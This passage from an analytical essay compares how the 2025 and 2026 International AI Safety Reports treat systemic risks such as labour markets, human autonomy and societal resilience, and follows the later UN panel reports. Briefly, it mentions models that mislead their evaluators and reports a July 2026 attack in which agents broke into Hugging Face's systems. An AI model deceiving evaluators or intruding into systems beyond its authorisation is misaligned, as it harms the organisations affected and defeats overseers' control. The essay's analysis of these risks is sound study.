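| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
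| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; AI R&D divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |
| Obstacles to managing risk | Technical and societal challenges | Technical and institutional challenges |
| Societal resilience | No section | A section of its own |

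The 2026 report dropped five of the six entries under systemic risks, and that category shrank from more than thirty pages to twelve. It dropped only one of the seven entries under malicious use and malfunctions, the one on bias.

### The reasons for a shorter list

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" after what they call extensive consultation. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is weakest, because governments there have to decide before good evidence is available. They also refer to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the 2023 summit stressed the dangers of the most capable models, such as misuse and loss of control, but also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio and colleagues left these broader effects to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

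A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics outside the narrower scope. It does not mention the AI R&D divide or market concentration, although the report also dropped the sections on both. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, even names concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews.

The focus on frontier capabilities explains some of these choices better than others. Labour markets fit it well, since economists disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Human autonomy fits less well, because a companion app can keep a lonely person talking for hours without an especially advanced model. Market concentration arguably fits better than autonomy does, since the cost of training the most advanced models keeps most competitors out. Thin evidence doesn't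 separate the entries that stayed from those that went either. The 2025 report had noted missing data on the environment and on remedies for the AI R&D divide.

The narrowing was already visible in October 2025, when Bengio presented the First Key Update, a short report on the areas that had changed most since January. Its highlights cover new training methods, gains in mathematics and coding, safeguards against weapons misuse, the labour market, and models that mislead their evaluators. Labour is the only one of the six systemic risks among them, and the update found little change in headline figures for jobs and wages. A short update has to leave things out, so this selection alone does not prove that the other five had been dropped. But the planning phase for the 2026 report ended in July 2025, and the narrower scope may have been settled by then.

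### A new definition, in two versions

In a footnote to its introduction, the 2026 report defines systemic risks as risks that result from the widespread deployment of "highly capable" general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This brings capabilities back into the definition, after the 2025 report had set them aside. If a cheap, older model put thousands of translators out of work, that would clearly meet the 2025 definition but might not meet the new one.

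The glossary defines systemic risks differently, as risks that arise from how developing and deploying AI "changes human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures", rather than directly from what AI can do. Of all the editions' definitions, this one is closest to the 2019 article. Unlike the 2025 definition, it includes a cause, which is AI's influence on structure. It leaves out the influence of structure on AI and does not mention incentives.

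Neither version explains why the list became shorter. When a publisher blocks crawlers because AI summaries take away its readers, an organisational practice has changed, and when a market shrinks to a few suppliers, societal structure has changed. Both would qualify under the glossary's wording. The 2026 report therefore improved its definition of the category while removing some of the entries that fitted it best.

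### What became of the missing entries

Several of the missing topics appear elsewhere in the report, usually in a smaller role. Single points of failure moved to the chapter on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues treat them as a problem of coordination between institutions. Wider adoption of AI in 2025 created more places where a shared fault could do damage. Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that using several suppliers would solve the problem. Models that different companies build separately seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses. If so, the ten banks with ten different systems in the earlier example would be much more likely to all fail together than the calculation for independent flaws suggests. The other half of the old entry, on how large firms become dominant, did not move to that chapter.

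The 2026 report keeps the divide between countries mainly as background. The cost of developing a leading model has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and American developers produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024. The section on labour also links the divide to incomes, citing one estimate that AI's effect on economic growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

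In the 2026 report, copyright appears as one reason to worry about secrecy over training data. Bengio and colleagues write that developers keep this data private to protect intellectual property, stay competitive and improve security, but that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted work. Secrecy matters for safety too, because developers can filter out data that would teach a model about biological threats, and outsiders cannot assess such choices without knowing what went into the model. The 2025 report had described a longer chain, in which lawsuits made developers secretive and publishers closed their websites, but the 2026 passage covers only the secrecy.

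The 2025 report asked how much energy AI uses and how that affects the climate, whereas the 2026 executive summary treats energy as a possible bottleneck that could slow AI down. Privacy has a glossary entry, and the chapter on resilience warns that a government able to analyse vast streams of data could use that data for surveillance. Bias has no similar replacement, though the 2026 report mentions related problems, such as safeguards that fail in languages that were rare in a model's training data.

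The discussion of the race between developers stays in the risk management chapter, under the heading of market failures. As in 2025, Bengio and colleagues apply the argument to governments too.

### Jobs since January 2025

The labour entry could draw on much more evidence than its predecessor. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most experiments in real workplaces found that AI made people 15% to 30% more productive at particular tasks. Yet two national studies, one in Denmark and one in the United States, found no relationship between the use of AI, or exposure to it, and overall employment. (An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way.)

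Research has found, however, that employment in the American jobs most exposed to AI has fallen for early-career workers since ChatGPT's release, while it has held steady or grown for older workers in the same jobs. A British study found that highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

These findings are compatible because a large loss in a small group barely changes a national total. Suppose young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of a country's workers. If a tenth of them lost their jobs and nobody else did, overall employment would fall by 0.2%, which a national study could easily miss.

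The entry also suggests that the difference between age groups depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the expert part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment in that job grows but wages fall. If it does the novice part, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages rise and employers need fewer people. A software company that uses AI to fix simple bugs may still want its senior programmers but have little work for beginners. In a related shift, freelance demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

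The gap had not closed by the summer of 2026. In August, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated "Canaries", their Stanford research on young workers. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they did not present the gap as a sign of general job losses.

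It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap. Remote work could also explain it, because many of the most exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners for remote teams, where they are harder to train and supervise. Remote work and chatbots both spread in the early 2020s, so comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can't separate their effects. It would help to compare exposed jobs that people must do on site with those they can do anywhere. If young workers fared equally badly in both, remote work would be an unlikely cause.

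The loss of junior jobs could become a structural problem if AI is at least part of the cause. In an invented example, a firm spends $30,000, net of the value of her work, to train a junior whose skills will later be worth $50,000 to whichever company employs her. There is a 70% chance that she stays, so the firm expects to get back $35,000 and hires her. Then AI takes over the simple tasks that used to cover part of her wage, and the net cost of training rises to $45,000. The firm now expects to lose $10,000 and stops hiring juniors, although training her would still create $5,000 more than it costs. Each firm would prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere, and eventually there would be fewer experienced people to hire.

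Bengio and colleagues do not describe this mechanism, though they list AI's effect on career paths as a gap in the evidence. They give competition one sentence, saying it could add to the pressure to automate as computing power becomes more plentiful and AI cheaper. The 2026 entry covers what has happened to workers better than the 2025 entry did, but explains less about why a firm might feel it had to adopt AI quickly. One possible remedy Bengio and colleagues mention is slowing AI deployment to give workers time to adapt, which few firms would do alone if their competitors carried on.

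### Human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that people can set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. It has two parts. Authenticity means that people's values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation. Agency means that they have the opportunity and freedom to carry out their choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding a situation and regulating one's behaviour. The entry covers three main ways AI might weaken these abilities.

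#### Loss of skill

People who delegate mental work to a machine may get worse at doing it themselves. The most striking evidence comes from a study of clinicians who began using AI to help detect tumours. After three months, their ability to find tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. The study followed working doctors, which makes it more realistic than a laboratory test. But a before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed in the same months, such as the mix of patients. The entry also leaves out the starting detection rate, so a reader can't tell how many more tumours the clinicians missed.

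A second study, with 666 participants, found that heavier users of AI tools scored much lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. "Cognitive offloading", the habit of handing mental effort to something else, seemed to explain the link. The participants assessed themselves. The study also measured only an association, and the reason for it may be that people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

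An AI tool can be worth using even if its users lose some skill. Suppose a clinician finds 80 of every 100 tumours on her own and 90 with AI, but after some months finds only 75 when the AI is switched off. Even if the AI is unavailable one day in ten, she will find 88.5 on average, up from 80. The lost skill matters most if a fault disables the same tool in every hospital at once. A single hospital has little reason to pay for practice sessions to prepare for such a fault, especially if its competitors spend the time treating patients. The 2026 report discusses lost skills and shared dependence on a few models in different chapters and does not combine them in this way.

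#### Reliance on automated advice

Researchers knew about automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's advice, from aviation long before chatbots. People overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag, and they followed its advice when it was wrong.

The largest experiment in the entry had 2,784 participants, who worked with AI on an annotation task in which some of its suggestions were wrong. They were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The result on effort suggests making it as easy to correct a mistake as to accept it. Bengio and colleagues add that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, and that designs that make users slow down and deliberate can help. Employers could also run "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend too much on a tool.

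In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the views it suggested, in their texts and in their own opinions. This is closer to the evidence that Maham and Küspert lacked in 2023, when they could show only what a model wrote. The experiment doesn't show that the shift lasts, or that it makes views converge across millions of users.

#### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots built for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity, followed by passing the time, reducing stress and seeking company.

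Some studies link heavy chatbot use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on social health. People who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more, so comparing heavy and light users at a single point in time can't show whether chatbots made anyone lonelier.

OpenAI has published figures on ChatGPT, which is not a companion app but attracts some of the same behaviour. Of its 700 million weekly users, about 0.15% (about a million people) show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07% (490,000) show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the psychosis or mania, since many people would have these conditions anyway. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, though some studies suggest that they can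 reinforce delusions in people who already have them. They also report that chatbots designed to treat depression produce small to moderate improvements.

#### The four questions applied

| Risk in the 2026 report | Harm without misuse or malfunction? | Persists if one actor behaves better? | Incentives shown, and direction | Remedy needs collective action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | Briefly: AI to structure | Yes, mostly within countries |
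| Loss of skill | Yes | Partly: an employer can protect its own staff | Partly: convenience for users, pressure on organisations to adopt | Partly |
| Automation bias | Usually no, since the advice has to be wrong | Partly: a better design helps that product's users | Partly, as above | Partly |
| AI companions | Yes | Partly: users can move to another app | Hardly | Partly |

The entry on autonomy does best on the first question. People can lose a skill or become dependent on a companion chatbot without the chatbot failing, and a tool that works well may even encourage reliance. The entry does less well on incentives, although two of its remarks are relevant. Users delegate work because it is convenient, so a rule that made them work without AI would go against what they want. Organisations and governments also feel pressure to deploy AI quickly, which leaves little time to study its effects.

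Bengio and colleagues report a concern that AI companions may encourage addictive behaviour, but they do not ask why a company would design one that does. A structural account would start with revenue. If an app makes more money the longer people talk to it, its maker could lose users to a less scrupulous rival by urging them to log off and see their friends. One could test this by comparing apps that charge a flat fee with apps that charge by use.

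The entry comes nearest to *Gradual Disempowerment* in its discussion of missing evidence. If people lose the skill to make decisions, they may lose the ability to oversee AI in critical sectors. Many small losses of autonomy could build up across economic and political systems until they pass a threshold and cause wider harm. Bengio and colleagues call this highly speculative and note that nobody has a good method for measuring it. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belonged to the 2026 writing group. Either they did not press for a longer treatment or their colleagues did not find the evidence persuasive. The glossary defines "collective autonomy" as the ability of a group to form and act on shared goals, but the entry is almost entirely about individuals.

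### Societal resilience

The new section on societal resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, starts from the assumption that safeguards will sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues sort the measures by what they do:

- *Resist*: make a shock less likely or less severe, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy a dangerous sequence.
- *Absorb*: keep essential services running during a shock, for example by isolating infected computers and switching to backups.
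- *Recover*: restore normal service afterwards, for example from copies stored offline.
- *Adapt*: make the next shock less harmful, for example by changing rules on liability.

For the labour market, the equivalent measures are monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining, and lifelong learning. According to the section, a weakness in one place can also undermine stronger parts elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work.

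Much of this agrees with what Dobbe had asked for a year earlier. According to the section, risks come from an AI model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions as well as from the model itself, which was his main point about system safety. Dobbe and Jess Whittlestone, who had helped to clarify structural risk in 2022, were both informal reviewers of the 2026 report, but this does not show that either of them asked for the section.

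To keep critical functions running when AI fails, the section recommends systems with a human in the loop, who reviews and approves the AI's actions. This is in tension with the entry on autonomy. The experiments on automation bias found that people often accept a machine's mistakes, especially when correcting them takes effort. A reviewer who has lost the necessary skill, or no longer expects errors, will offer less protection than the recommendation implies.

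The section's most structural passage explains why societies spend too little on resilience. The benefits spread widely, so whoever pays for a measure receives only part of them. Suppose an offline backup costs a hospital $1 million and saves it $600,000 in expected losses. It also saves neighbouring hospitals $800,000, because they would otherwise have to take its patients. The region as a whole would gain from the backup, but the hospital won't buy it unless others contribute at least $400,000. Bengio and colleagues list ways to close such gaps, including tax credits, public purchasing, liability rules and insurance.

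They also list recent funding. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and the UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million. These sums are tiny compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is much larger, but it covers several causes, and technical solutions for resilience are only one of them. The claim that funding remains small therefore depends on how much of that pledge goes to resilience and how soon.

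The 2019 article had instead asked for shared norms and institutions that change the incentives behind a risk. Most resilience measures act only after something has gone wrong. For example, a stock of vaccines saves lives in an epidemic but gives AI developers no reason to test a model for longer.

Liability and insurance are exceptions because they change the cost of careless behaviour, as the $50 million penalty did for the ten developers. Bengio and colleagues mention them mainly as ways to pay for resilience. They note elsewhere that it is unclear whether existing liability law can cope with AI, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread among developers, businesses and users.

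A country can build resilience by itself, for example by stockpiling medicines or securing its hospitals' computers, whereas the remedies of 2019, such as treaties, need other governments to agree and keep their word. Resilience is therefore a reasonable second line of defence if states fail to cooperate, though it cannot replace cooperation against harms that a society could not absorb, such as a nuclear war. As the section acknowledges, there is little evidence that any of these measures works against AI in particular. The section also leaves open how much defensive research helps attackers, who can use the same tools to find flaws.

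### What the UN panel took up

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared five months after the 2026 report. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio is involved in both projects, as are Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 report.

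The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered most of what the 2026 report had dropped, including market concentration and the divide between countries. Like the 2025 report, it attributed concentration to economies of scale. It also warned that concentration could allow authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability, the kind of risk that Dobbe had found missing from the 2025 report.

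The panel attributes bias partly to the same concentration. If most models learn from the same data, they may all reflect dominant languages and perspectives. The Standard reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages but developers train current models for only a small fraction of them, and that mistakes in machine translation can affect medical diagnoses. On the environment, Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* mentions the concern that data centres could harm nearby communities. The panel also touches on privacy and copyright when it discusses political power and private investment.

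This division of labour between the two bodies did not last long. In September 2026 the panel presented a second report to the UN General Assembly, on AI agents, misaligned goals and loss of control. The panel was responding to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. That summer, he said, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory."

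In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two statements use different definitions. The 2026 report reserves the term for AI that people have no clear way to bring back under control, and people did stop the July attack. The panel's definition is broader and covers situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Events between the two statements probably also explain much of the difference.

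The panel's account of the attack is partly structural. According to Hindustan Times, the panel no longer regards AI safety as a matter for each company alone, because a failure in one organisation's agents can spread quickly to other organisations and across borders. The panel calls for governing what agents do together as well as individual models. Its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

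The International AI Safety Report does not appear to have had another edition or Key Update by December 2026. Its latest account of systemic risks therefore relies on research from before December 2025 and does not cover the Hugging Face attack or the August figures on young workers.
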